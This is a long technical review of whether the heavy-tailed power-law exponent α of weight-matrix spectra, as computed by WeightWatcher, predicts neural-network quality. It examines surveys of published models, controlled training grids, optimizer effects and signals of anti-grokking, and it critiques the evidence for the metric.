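The arithmetic of the bands is correct, but the balance point is at α = 2 because Martin sums the eigenvalues. Summing their squares would put it at α = 3, as he also shows. He gets the plain sum by keeping only the first term of a series for SETOL's layer quality. The next term contains the mean of the squared eigenvalues, which for α below 3 grows without limit as the tail gets longer. The derivation is therefore weakest near α = 2, the value it is meant to explain, because the term he drops can be larger there than the one he keeps.

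Martin describes the claim that good layers have α ≈ 2 as empirical, with the renormalization argument as support. He notes that scale invariance alone does not imply α = 2, and that he has not proved that any training method converges to it. In the five layers with an average α of 2.00, the four bands were unbalanced, contributing 0.79, 0.64, 0.76 and 1.80 times their mean. He suggests that sampling effects, the cut-off at the largest eigenvalue or departures from a power law may explain the imbalance.

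A comparison of two optimizers in the same paper is also evidence against a simple link between α and quality. Martin trained the same kind of digit network with AdamW, a standard optimizer, and with Muon, which equalizes the singular values of each update. Both networks reached similar accuracy after 20 passes through the data. With AdamW, the first layer's α dropped below 2 almost at once and stayed there while accuracy rose. With Muon, α in the first two layers settled near 4 and approached 2 only over hundreds of further passes. Martin used different fitting settings for the first layer in the two cases, so those values are not strictly comparable, but α in the second layer also differed, at near 2 with AdamW and near 4 with Muon.

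### Noise as the source of the tails

Heavy tails can also arise from the mechanics of training, without any connection to quality. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method, estimates the direction of each step from a random batch. Take a model with one weight w that predicts y as wx. With learning rate η and a batch of one example, the update is

w ← (1 − ηx²)w + ηxy.

Each step multiplies the current weight w by the random factor 1 − ηx², where η is the step size. A run of large factors occasionally makes w very large, and over many steps w follows a distribution with a power-law tail, even if x and the errors in y are Gaussian. If x is Gaussian with variance 1, the variance of w becomes infinite at η = 2/3 with batches of one and at η = 5/3 with batches of ten. Smaller batches and larger steps therefore give heavier tails.

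*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020), by Hodgkinson and Mahoney, develops this mechanism for more general models. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) points out that the repeated multiplication is enough to produce heavy tails, even without heavy-tailed noise in the gradients.

The theory concerns the distribution of the weights, while α describes the spectrum of a matrix. Hodgkinson and Mahoney leave open how the two are related. They suggest that heavy-tailed spectra could come from heavy-tailed weights, correlations between weights, or both. *SETOL* reports Laplace-distributed weights, so heavy-tailed weights are unlikely to be the main cause in most trained layers.

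If noise determined α, then α would depend on the learning rate and batch size, and would correlate with model quality only where changing those settings also improved the model. The MiniAlexNet experiment fits this account as well as it fits HT-SR, because reducing the batch size increased both the noise and the test accuracy.

### Heavy tails without noise

Heavy tails can also arise without the noise that comes from random batches. In *Crafting heavy-tails in weight matrix spectrum without gradient noise*, Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues trained networks on the full data set at every step and still obtained heavy-tailed spectra. A single α measured at the end of training therefore does not show how the tail arose.

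A link between heavy tails and network quality is more plausible when the tails arise without noise, because they may then reflect something the network has learned. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) tests this in a student–teacher setting where the correct directions are known. After training, the space spanned by the 100 leading singular vectors had aligned with the teacher's directions. In one example, the teacher had five directions, and the trained spectrum had five leading outliers along with a heavy-tailed bulk. The networks with heavy-tailed spectra also generalized better than those in the paper's two other cases. However, the teacher's labels contained a pattern worth learning, and training on misleading labels could presumably produce heavy tails too. Even with a good α, one would therefore still need evidence that the directions behind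 it are useful.

Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) propose a random matrix model, not tied to any one optimizer, in which heavy tails can come from complex correlations in the data, a lower training "temperature", or less random eigenvectors. The strength of the repulsion between eigenvalues controls the tail, which could explain why very different networks have similar spectra. The model links the exponent α to learned structure, but not uniquely, since several causes can produce the same α. They take the correlation between heavy tails and performance from earlier experiments rather than deriving it.

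The power law may also come directly from the data. In natural images, for instance, the variance along successive principal directions falls off roughly as a power law. A single linear layer that starts at zero and learns by noiseless gradient descent to reproduce its input shows how this can affect the weights. Early in training, its singular values are proportional to the variances of the data along those directions. If the k-th largest variance falls as 1/√k, the k-th eigenvalue of the weight spectrum falls as 1/k, which corresponds to the supposedly ideal α = 2 even though the layer still performs badly. As training continues, all the singular values approach 1, the reconstruction becomes perfect and the tail disappears. Real networks are nonlinear and need not behave this way, but the example shows that a difference in α between models trained on different data may reflect the data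 more than the quality of the training.

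## Surveys of published models

None of these theories establishes that α tracks test error, so the case for α as a diagnostic rests on measurements of real models. Most later claims go back to one survey, *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, in which Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021) downloaded hundreds of pretrained models, mostly image classifiers, and computed several metrics from the weights with WeightWatcher. They then compared these metrics with the test accuracies that the models' publishers had reported, without training any models or using any training or test data.

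### Where weighted alpha comes from

Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, had introduced the survey's main metric, weighted alpha, in a study of more than 50 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They preferred it to the plain average of α partly because the plain average predicted accuracy less reliably. They also had a theoretical reason, an approximate relation between α and the sum of the squared weights, ‖W‖²:

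α log λ_max ≈ log ‖W‖².

Martin and Mahoney derive the relation α log λ_max ≈ log ‖W‖² for square random matrices with Pareto-distributed entries and μ < 2, a far heavier tail than trained weights have. A single eigenvalue dominates such a matrix, so ‖W‖² ≈ Nλ_max. Since λ_max grows as N^(4/μ − 1), the ratio of log ‖W‖² to log λ_max is about 1 + μ/(4 − μ). This is similar to the matrix's exponent, α = 1 + μ/2. At μ = 1, for example, the ratio is 1.33 and α is 1.5. For trained networks, Martin and Mahoney rely on the observation that the two sides of the relation tend to rise together.

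Weighted alpha is therefore partly a norm, and it can reverse HT-SR's prediction about α. When a layer's λ_max is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so a larger α lowers weighted alpha, which is supposed to indicate a better model. The 2019 study's ResNets, a family of image classifiers with shortcuts between layers, have such layers. The most accurate of these ResNets, at 79.3%, had a weighted alpha of −1.74.

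### Four series of image classifiers

The 2021 survey examines four series of models most closely. VGG, ResNet and DenseNet are families of image classifiers whose members differ mainly in depth, and ResNet-1K is a larger set of ResNets from another repository. The table gives R² for a linear fit that predicts accuracy from a single metric.

| Series | Models | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha | Log α-norm |
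|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

(The paper's table counts six VGG models, but its plot lists eight, and the rank correlations fit eight.)

Weighted alpha did best on the two ResNet series, but the spectral norm, which ignores the shape of the spectrum, did better on VGG and DenseNet. For the 19 ResNet-1K models, predictions from weighted alpha were typically off by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the spectral norm.

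All four metrics put the five ResNets in perfect order of accuracy, but each deeper ResNet is also more accurate than the last. With so few models, it is impossible to tell whether a metric measures quality or size.

The results may also depend on how one scales the weights. The weighted alphas put two of the six pairs of DenseNets in the wrong order in the 2019 study and none in the 2021 survey. One possible reason is that Martin and colleagues rescaled convolutional weights in 2021. For 3 × 3 filters this multiplies every eigenvalue by 4.5, which adds 0.65α to each layer's term.

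### The full collection

The supplement to the preprint by Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) covers 211 image models in 27 series, where a series is one architecture trained on one data set. The main text gives the number of models as 108, but that is the number of regressions (27 series times four metrics). The main text's summary table also contains average R² values above 1, which are impossible. The following averages are calculated from the supplement's results for each series.

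| Average over | Statistic | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 ImageNet series | R² | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 13 ImageNet series | Rank correlation with test error | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 14 other series | R² | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 14 other series | Rank correlation with test error | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Over all 27 series, weighted alpha and the Frobenius norm are practically tied, with average R² of 0.68 and 0.66 and rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.65. Weighted alpha is clearly better on ImageNet, but Martin and Mahoney had developed it on ImageNet models. The Frobenius norm did better on the other data sets, which come closer to a fresh test. These series have only about six models each, so their averages are uncertain.

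Some individual results differ greatly from those in the main text. For 12 VGG models from the second repository, R² was 0.27 for weighted alpha and 0.75 for the spectral norm. For six ResNets trained on bird photographs, R² was 0.08 for weighted alpha, whose ranking of the models was slightly reversed, and 0.94 for the Frobenius norm.

The selection of models probably makes all the metrics look better than they are. Martin and colleagues removed two models as outliers after looking at the plots, and dropped one series because it showed no trend with the norms. They also write that they kept only series with at least five models and a positive correlation, but the supplement includes series of four models and some negative correlations.

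### Comparing different architectures

Martin and colleagues advise caution in comparing models with very different architectures, because α changes with depth differently in each. In VGG models it rises from about 2 in the first convolutional layers to about 5 in the last, then drops to between 2 and 2.5 in the final dense layers. In the deepest ResNet it stays near 2 almost throughout, while in DenseNets it varies widely and reaches 8. Martin and colleagues suggest that stable, low values let information flow better through the network, and that DenseNets have too many connections. But DenseNets are more accurate than VGG models despite reaching higher α values.

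Predicting a model's accuracy from its weighted alpha can produce large errors. The 2019 study lists four models with a weighted alpha between 1.81 and 1.84: two narrow versions of ResNet18 (50.5% and 63.0% accuracy), VGG11 (69.0%) and a 50-layer SE-ResNeXt (79.0%). Weighted alpha can also fail to decrease as accuracy improves within a single architecture. Martin and Mahoney report three architectures as counterexamples, including FDMobileNet, where weighted alpha rose from 6.40 to 7.10 as accuracy rose from 44% to 65%.

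### GPT, GPT2 and scale collapse

The language models GPT and GPT2-small have the same number of layers, but OpenAI, which made both, trained GPT2-small on more and better text. Weighted alpha nevertheless ranks GPT as the better model (7.01 for GPT, 9.62 for GPT2-small), as do the two norms and the log α-norm. One can see why by dividing weighted alpha by the average of log λ_max, which gives an average of α weighted by each layer's log λ_max.

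| Model | Average log λ_max | Weighted alpha | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.72 | 7.01 | 4.08 |
| GPT2-small | 2.54 | 9.62 | 3.79 |
| GPT2-medium | 2.58 | 9.74 | 3.78 |
| GPT2-large | 1.99 | 7.67 | 3.85 |
| GPT2-xl | 1.92 | 7.17 | 3.73 |

The ratio is 8% higher for GPT than for GPT2-small, as HT-SR predicts for the weaker model. But GPT's average log λ_max is 32% lower, which outweighs the difference in shape. A typical largest eigenvalue is about 50 in GPT and 350 in GPT2-small. Martin and colleagues call this scale collapse, in which the norms of some layers change dramatically while those of others hardly change.

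They instead use the unweighted mean of α, which doesn't depend on scale and puts GPT and GPT2-small in the right order. Many layers of GPT have a large α, up to 12, while no layer of GPT2-small has an α above 6. However, this is only one pair of models, and a random ordering would be right half the time. The two models also differ in vocabulary and context length.

Mean α tracks performance much less well among the larger GPT2 models. It is 3.82 for medium, 3.97 for large and 3.81 for xl, although performance improves with size. If each matrix's α had an error of 0.3, the average over GPT2-medium's 98 matrices would have an error of about 0.03, so the difference of 0.01 between medium and xl is negligible. The difference between medium and large is bigger, but mean α rises there when it should fall. Weighted alpha orders the three models correctly, but almost entirely because λ_max falls.

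Martin and colleagues recommend weighted α for ranking good models within a series, and mean α for distinguishing good models from poor ones. Someone with an unfamiliar model can follow this advice only if they already know whether the model is well trained. Martin and colleagues also turned to mean α for GPT because weighted α had failed there, so the GPT comparison is not an independent test of mean α.

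Martin and colleagues' other example of scale collapse is a small ResNet for CIFAR-10, before and after compression. Compression lowered its accuracy from 91.45% to 91.02%, so the original should have had the smaller spectral norms, but its norms were larger. Mean α was lower for the original, as predicted. Yet two layers of the original had an α far above 6 and no layer of the compressed model did, which they interpret as an improvement from compression. They thus credit α both for favouring the original and for favouring the compressed model. The difference in accuracy is 43 of 10,000 test images, which could arise by chance between two equally good models.

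### Later scans of language models

Practitioners have since applied α to much larger language models. Martin's November 2026 paper shows histograms of α by layer for OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss 20B and 120B, and for the instruction-tuned models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. Shaded bands, which he calls heuristic, mark the values that Martin considers too low or too high. For Qwen2.5 he first subtracts the base model's weights, so α describes the change made by instruction tuning, and a range calibrated on complete weight matrices may not apply.

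The histograms come with no independent measure of whether a flagged layer is faulty. Outsiders cannot measure the generalization gap of the whole model because neither developer has released its training data, and there is no agreed definition of error for a single layer. Testing whether the flagged layers are faulty would require an intervention, such as retraining them and checking whether the model improves on new data.

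In the 2021 survey, between 10% and 20% of nearly 10,000 weight matrices from published models had an α below 2, the value below which Martin now diagnoses overfitting. Either many respected models contain overfitted layers, or this cut-off often flags layers that aren't overfitted. Surveys of published models can't settle this because they include few models known to be bad. Mason-Williams and colleagues object that even if good models have a good α, a model with a good α isn't necessarily good. To infer that it is good, one also needs to know how often bad models have a good α.

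Two larger collections, of 51 pretrained language models and of 499 models, come up in later sections.

### Predictors trained on many small networks

Because comparable models were scarce, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues at Google (*Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, 2020) trained their own, with about 30,000 small convolutional networks on each of four image data sets. The networks all had the same architecture, with 4,970 weights, but each had a randomly chosen optimizer, learning rate and other settings. For each layer, the team computed the mean, variance and five percentiles of the weights and of the biases, which gave 56 numbers per network. They fitted an ensemble of decision trees to predict accuracy from these numbers, using 15,000 networks from each data set, and tested it on the rest. R² was between 0.984 and 0.993, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for predictions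 from the training settings alone.

This is strong evidence that accuracy can be predicted from weights, but not that α in particular predicts it. Shuffling the weights within a layer would leave all 56 numbers unchanged, but would destroy the correlations that are essential to HT-SR and, most likely, the network's accuracy. Martin and colleagues cite this work as validating their basic result, and Unterthiner and colleagues cite Martin and Mahoney as confirming theirs. Both groups agree that weights carry information about quality, but only Martin's group tested the power-law exponent.

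The high R² also depends on the collection. Many of the networks had learned nothing and were guessing, and such failures are easy to recognize. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with two of the optimizers, the largest offset in the final layer perfectly separated the failures from the rest. None of the networks overfitted noticeably, so the experiment could not show whether the weights reveal overfitting.

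Unterthiner and colleagues also tested their predictors on networks unlike those used to fit them. When the predictors were transferred between data sets, their rank correlation with test accuracy was 0.60 to 0.80. For 216 much larger ResNets that were able to overfit, it was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 at three network widths. The correlations with training accuracy were higher, at 0.30, 0.62 and 0.50, so the predictors may mainly measure how well a network fits its training examples. In these ResNets, training accuracy itself had a rank correlation of 0.64 to 0.83 with test accuracy, so it is a much better guide when the training log is available.

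Accuracy is also easier to predict than the generalization gap. In *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (2024), which Mahoney co-wrote, similar layer statistics predicted the accuracy of small MNIST networks with an R² of 0.987, but their generalization gap with an R² of 0.393. For CIFAR-10 networks, the values were 0.965 and 0.909. A learned summary of the weights did only slightly better on the MNIST gap, with an R² of 0.402.

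*Leveraging weights signals* (2025) extends the approach to reinforcement learning, using layer statistics to predict how well agents perform in unfamiliar environments. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) predicts the final accuracy of networks that are still training. All such predictors need a large collection of similar networks with known scores. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) provides one for vision transformers, a newer architecture, but training thousands of comparable large language models for this purpose would be too expensive.

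## Training runs in which one factor is varied

Published models differ in many ways at once, so a survey of them cannot show which difference makes α correlate with accuracy. In a controlled grid, researchers choose a few values for each hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training, such as depth, batch size or learning rate) and train a network for every combination. They can then compare networks that differ in only one hyperparameter and check whether the metric and the test error change together. A grid also contains badly trained networks, which surveys of published models mostly lack.

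Even in a grid of training runs, a correlation between α and test error may not be causal. If smaller batches lower both, the two will correlate whenever batch size varies, but lowering α by other means may not reduce the test error.

### Early grids and the failure of norms

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran the first large study of this kind. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for every combination of seven hyperparameters with three values each, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Repeat runs and a second data set brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training each network at the same training loss, because otherwise the training loss alone would have predicted much of the generalization gap. They then compared more than 40 measures with this gap.

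"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" computes Kendall's rank correlation between a measure and the generalization gap within small groups of networks that differ in one hyperparameter. Its statistic, Ψ, averages these correlations over the groups for each hyperparameter, and then over the seven hyperparameters. The paper illustrates the effect with a measure that perfectly reflects depth and is otherwise random. In its collection of networks, this measure would have a pooled rank correlation of 0.36 with the gap, but a Ψ of only 0.11.

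The table gives some of their results. Positive numbers mean that larger values of the measure went with larger gaps, as theory predicts. The path norm is the sum, over all routes through the network, of the product of the squared weights along each route. Dropout randomly switches off units during training.

| Measure | Only depth varies | Only dropout varies | Only learning rate varies | All networks pooled | Ψ |
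|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.91 | 0 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Bound from spectral norms | −0.91 | −0.76 | −0.67 | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Norm of all weights | 0.33 | −0.52 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

The bound built on the product of the layers' spectral norms tended to fall as the generalization gap grew, whichever of the seven hyperparameters varied. When only depth varied, it did exactly as badly as the number of parameters. A product of norms usually grows with every added layer, while the deeper networks here had smaller gaps. That doesn't explain why the bound also failed when dropout or the learning rate varied, since neither changes the number of layers. The best measures were based on how far one can perturb the weights before the training error rises, and computing them requires data.

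An average such as Ψ can hide complete failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) therefore evaluates 24 of these measures by their worst case. The researchers took pairs of settings that differed in one hyperparameter, trained ten networks with each setting, and counted how often a measure wrongly predicted which network had the larger gap. Every measure was wrong every time for at least one pair of settings. This standard is severe because they tested a very large number of pairs, but someone with a single downloaded model cannot tell whether it is one of the failing cases.

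Dziugaite and colleagues also discarded pairs whose gaps differed by less than the noise between runs. Of 4,000 pairs that differed in width, only 328 remained, so most comparisons between widths would have reflected noise. Norm-based measures did best in their study when the learning rate varied, but several norms had failed that test in the 2019 study. Most of the networks in the 2019 study were trained with dropout, while the later ones were trained without it, and the performance of norms seems to depend on such choices.

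*Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) shows that changing the optimizer or its learning rate can greatly change the path norm. Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing, using training sets of increasing size. With one optimizer, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it started at about 0.1 and no longer moved steadily in one direction. Lowering Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 brought it back above 100,000. The test error hardly differed between the three cases. The path norm had been the most successful norm in the 2019 study. It doesn't change when one doubles the weights in one layer of a ReLU network and halves those in the next, so this kind of rescaling doesn't explain the instability.

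The two large comparisons did not include α. Nearly all their networks also fitted the training data almost perfectly, which makes the generalization gap almost equal to the test error, so the results cannot show which of the two a metric tracks.

### Simpson's paradox

Pooling can even reverse a relationship. Suppose someone trains three shallow and three deep networks, and varies only the batch size within each group.

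| Group | α | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 | 74%, 72%, 70% |
| Deep | 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 | 84%, 82%, 80% |

Among networks of the same depth, accuracy falls by 4 percentage points for each unit increase in α. A line fitted to all six networks rises by 4.2 points per unit, because the deep networks have both higher α and higher accuracy. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. At a given depth, a lower α indicates the better batch size, but choosing the network with the lowest α overall would give 74% accuracy when 84% was available.

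Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found this pattern in about 150 image classifiers from a 2020 contest on predicting generalization. One collection contained VGG-like networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the other contained "network-in-network" models trained on photographs of house numbers. Each collection was divided into groups of networks that had the same depth but varied in batch size, dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The table gives the average within-group rank correlation between each metric and test accuracy, which is expected to be negative for every metric. The last metric is the KS distance of the power-law fit.

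| Metric, averaged over layers | VGG-like (6 groups) | Network-in-network (4 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| α | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| Log spectral norm | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Log Frobenius norm | 0.07 | −0.57 |
| Weighted alpha | 0.11 | −0.53 |
| KS distance | −0.22 | −0.66 |

α had the expected sign in all ten groups, and the spectral norm had the wrong sign in all ten. When Martin and Mahoney pooled the network-in-network groups, both trends reversed: α rose with accuracy and the spectral norm fell. They conclude that α follows changes in training settings at a fixed depth, while the spectral norm follows depth. The evidence about depth is thin, since the four network-in-network groups have only three different depths, and pooling the VGG-like groups reversed neither trend.

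The result for α within groups is stronger. In one network-in-network group, the networks with higher training accuracy had lower test accuracy, but lower α still went with higher test accuracy (rank correlation −0.87). The Frobenius norm did equally well in that group, however, and the KS distance did slightly better than α over the whole collection. Martin and Mahoney also adopted mean α as a metric after a preliminary look at the same data, and they left layers with an α of 8 or more out of the average, although HT-SR treats a high α as a sign of poor training.

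They argue that weighted alpha avoids the paradox by combining shape and scale, and that this explains its success in the 2021 survey. Weighted alpha has the right trend for the pooled network-in-network models. But in five of the six VGG-like groups its rank correlation was between −0.06 and 0.10, and in the sixth it was 0.70, in the wrong direction. Changes in shape and scale can cancel each other. For example, if a better network has an α of 3.6 instead of 4.0 and a log λ_max of 1.11 instead of 1.00, weighted alpha is 4.0 for both networks.

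### 360 translation models

Yang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of α and similar metrics on language models. They trained 360 transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to translate German into English. The models formed two grids of 200, with 40 models in both. One grid combined five training-set sizes (from 160,000 to 2.56 million sentence pairs), eight learning rates and five widths. The other replaced the widths with five depths, from four to eight layers. The researchers measured quality by BLEU, which scores the overlap between a translation and a human reference, and computed 28 metrics, some of which need data.

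Unlike the image classifiers in the earlier grids, these models did not fit their training data perfectly, so a smaller generalization gap did not always mean better test quality. Shape metrics mostly tracked the BLEU score on test data, while scale metrics tracked the gap and often ranked models in the reverse order of their test quality.

For each training-set size, they estimated the best learning rate and depth, then compared only the models with those settings. The shape metrics improved with BLEU, as HT-SR predicts, though this comparison has only five points, which differ mainly in the amount of data. They also followed each model through training and correlated the metrics with BLEU across epochs (passes through the training data). Finally, they varied one hyperparameter at a time. Shape metrics tracked BLEU particularly well when the learning rate or the amount of data varied, and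 several ranked the training-set sizes almost perfectly. Varying the depth was uninformative because BLEU hardly changed between four and eight layers.

Some of the shape metrics also depend on scale. During training, the metric with the highest median correlation was the decay rate of an exponential fitted to the spectrum, followed by τ, the corresponding rate in the truncated power law. Larger weights lower both rates, and models with larger norms tended to have higher BLEU scores, so part of the rates' success may come from their inverse relationship with scale. The KS distance of the truncated power-law fit and the exponent β, which do not depend on scale, were also among the better metrics during training, so shape seems to matter too. β did poorly when width varied, as did stable rank, which tends to be larger in larger matrices.

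When Yang and colleagues added badly trained models with very high learning rates (1.5 and 2.0), these models reversed the pooled trend, but the trends within groups did not reverse. They also note that some ways of training models less well can make a metric correlate with quality in the wrong direction, and they regard HT-SR as a theory about well-trained models.

The advice in the 2021 survey was circular in the same way, which is a serious problem for α as a diagnostic. A developer who has tuned a model family well can use a shape metric to compare its members, but a user who downloads a model can't interpret the metric without already knowing whether the developer tuned the model well. Comparing the model with one of known quality would help, provided both had the same architecture and similar training.

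Yang and colleagues also applied the metrics to 51 pretrained language models, including BERT and GPT2. They assumed that a larger or deeper model in a series is better, so the test measures whether a metric follows size. Shape metrics other than stable rank did better than scale metrics, but none had a particularly strong rank correlation. In a set of 24 small BERT models, the KS distance of the truncated fit improved with both width and depth, while τ improved with width but got worse with depth. The plain power law had been less reliable than the truncated one on the translation models but did better on the pretrained ones. Yang and colleagues take this as further evidence that HT-SR suits high-quality models.

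### Changing the training data

More recent experiments test whether the spectrum shows what kind of data a developer used. In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that score well on benchmarks without becoming more capable in general. They trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters four times, on about 1.2 trillion tokens (word fragments) each time. Two runs used varied data throughout, one with the usual falling learning rate and one with a rate that stayed high. In the other two, they narrowed the first half of the data, in one run by repeating a tenth of it ten times and in the other by having another model rewrite it in more common words and standard forms. The narrow data ended at about 36,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of weight matrices with an α between 2 and 6.

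| Run | 20,000 steps | 40,000 steps | 72,000 steps (end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied data | 81.7 | 79.0 | 78.6 |
| Varied data, learning rate kept high | 57.6 | 57.6 | 61.2 |
| Repeated data, then varied | 79.9 | 81.7 | 81.3 |
| Rewritten data, then varied | 77.2 | 78.1 | 77.2 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the model recovers from repetition, while rewriting leaves lasting damage. The percentages match a total of 224 matrices, seven in each of 32 layers, so the final gap between the varied and the rewritten run is only three matrices. With one run per condition, that gap could easily be chance. The varied run's count fell by six between 20,000 and 40,000 steps, and the run with repeated data finished with a higher share than the run with varied data.

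The learning rate had a far larger effect, about 39 matrices at the end of training. This warning may be correct, since a model usually improves when the learning rate falls late in training. But an outsider who sees an unusual share of layers outside the range could not attribute it to the data.

Zou and colleagues report clearer differences in individual layers, especially in the value matrices of the deeper attention layers, and agree that the overall share of matrices with α between 2 and 6 hides many differences. They also removed duplicated prompts from the training data of a model that handles both images and text. The share fell from 61.6% to 58.9%, yet scores improved in four of five benchmark categories. Among published models with about 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL and AndesVL have almost the same share, at 69.0% and 69.6%, but score 52% and 27% on MathVision, a test of mathematical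 reasoning with images.

### Changing the optimizer

The optimizer can also alter the spectrum without a matching change in quality. As expected from its equalized updates, Muon produces flatter weight spectra than Adam. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that transformers have higher matrix entropy under Muon from the beginning of training, averaged over ten random starts. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) finds higher stable rank and entropy under Muon in all three kinds of attention matrix it examines. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) finds higher stable rank under Muon in most layers of networks that classify three-dimensional shapes.

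In *HTMuon*, Pang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with Muon that had lower perplexity, meaning they predicted text better, than models trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. On a simple reading of HT-SR, Muon's flatter spectra would instead be a sign of worse training.

| Parameters | Adam | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 32.21 | 31.85 | 28.80 |
| 135 million | 23.01 | 23.33 | 22.23 |
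| 350 million | 17.11 | 16.96 | 16.81 |

Pang and colleagues nevertheless argue that Muon's light tails limit its quality. In their comparison at the two smaller sizes, the related optimizer COSMOS gave a lower mean α and a lower perplexity than Muon. This agrees with HT-SR, but the optimizers also differ in other ways, so the tails may not explain the difference in perplexity.

The link between a flatter spectrum and a better model also depends on the task. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), Muon kept the stable rank high in a small language model and achieved a lower validation loss than AdamW. In a small image classifier with a matched architecture and training budget, AdamW did better. The paper suggests that flat updates help when a network needs many directions at once and can hurt when it needs only a few.

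In tests by Pang and colleagues, the perplexities of 350-million-parameter models trained with AdamW and Muon differed by less than 1%. Muon tends to produce flatter spectra, but its models can be better than, worse than, or about as good as those trained with AdamW. A range of α calibrated on networks trained with Adam may therefore be misleading for networks trained with Muon. Users of open-weight models already face this problem, since the large language models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were trained with Muon.

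## Detecting overfitting during very long training

Following a single network through training keeps the architecture, data and optimizer fixed, which avoids comparing models trained with different optimizers. Researchers can measure test accuracy at every stage and check whether a spectral signal appears when the network starts to overfit. Prakash and Martin did this with much longer training runs than usual in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (February 2026) and in their May 2026 paper.

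### Grokking and anti-grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training examples almost perfectly early on but does badly on new ones. Many thousands of steps later, its test accuracy rises steeply. Researchers first described this in 2022, in networks trained on small arithmetic tasks.

Most grokking experiments end once test accuracy is high. Prakash and Martin kept training, and test accuracy fell again while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this anti-grokking and first reported it in a workshop paper, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025). Other researchers had already described "ungrokking", in which a network loses its test accuracy after retraining on a smaller data set, but anti-grokking happens without any change to the data.

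In the February paper, accuracy fell but remained well above chance, although the abstract describes the fall as a return to chance. The network trained on handwritten digits ended at about 0.5, compared with 0.1 for guessing, and the network trained on arithmetic averaged 0.68, compared with less than 0.01 for guessing.

A network that has not yet grokked and one in anti-grokking both have near-perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy, so accuracy alone may not distinguish them. Prakash and Martin argue that the weights do distinguish them.

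### The trap test

Their main signal is the correlation trap. To find traps in a layer, WeightWatcher performs these steps:

1. Shuffle the entries of W at random, which gives a matrix of the same shape with the same numbers in new positions.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix.
3. Fit the Marchenko–Pastur law to their bulk, which gives an estimate of σ² and therefore of the upper edge λ₊.
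4. Count the eigenvalues that exceed λ₊ by more than the Tracy–Widom fluctuations. These are the traps.

Comparing a shuffled W with the Marchenko–Pastur law gives a clearer test than comparing W itself. A trained matrix often has a heavy tail that blurs the edge of the bulk, but its shuffled version should follow the law closely unless the entries are unusual. Prakash and Martin report that repeating the shuffle changes the count slightly, but never enough to confuse one phase with another.

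### Three experiments

The digit network has two hidden layers of 200 units. Prakash and Martin trained it on only 1,000 MNIST images, 100 of each digit, and multiplied its initial weights by 8, since large initial weights tend to delay generalization. They trained it for 10⁷ steps, or two million passes through the data. Test accuracy peaked at around a million steps and then fell.

The second network is a one-layer transformer that learns modular addition. It receives two numbers and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113.

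| Experiment | Measurement | Before grokking | Grokking | Anti-grokking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no weight decay | Traps in first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 ± 5.6 |
| MNIST, no weight decay | Traps in second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST, weight decay 0.01 | Traps in first layer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| MNIST, weight decay 0.01 | Traps in second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Modular addition | Test accuracy | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
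| Modular addition | Mean traps per matrix | 0 | 0 | 4.88 |

In modular addition, all eight weight matrices had traps after the decline, between three and seven each.

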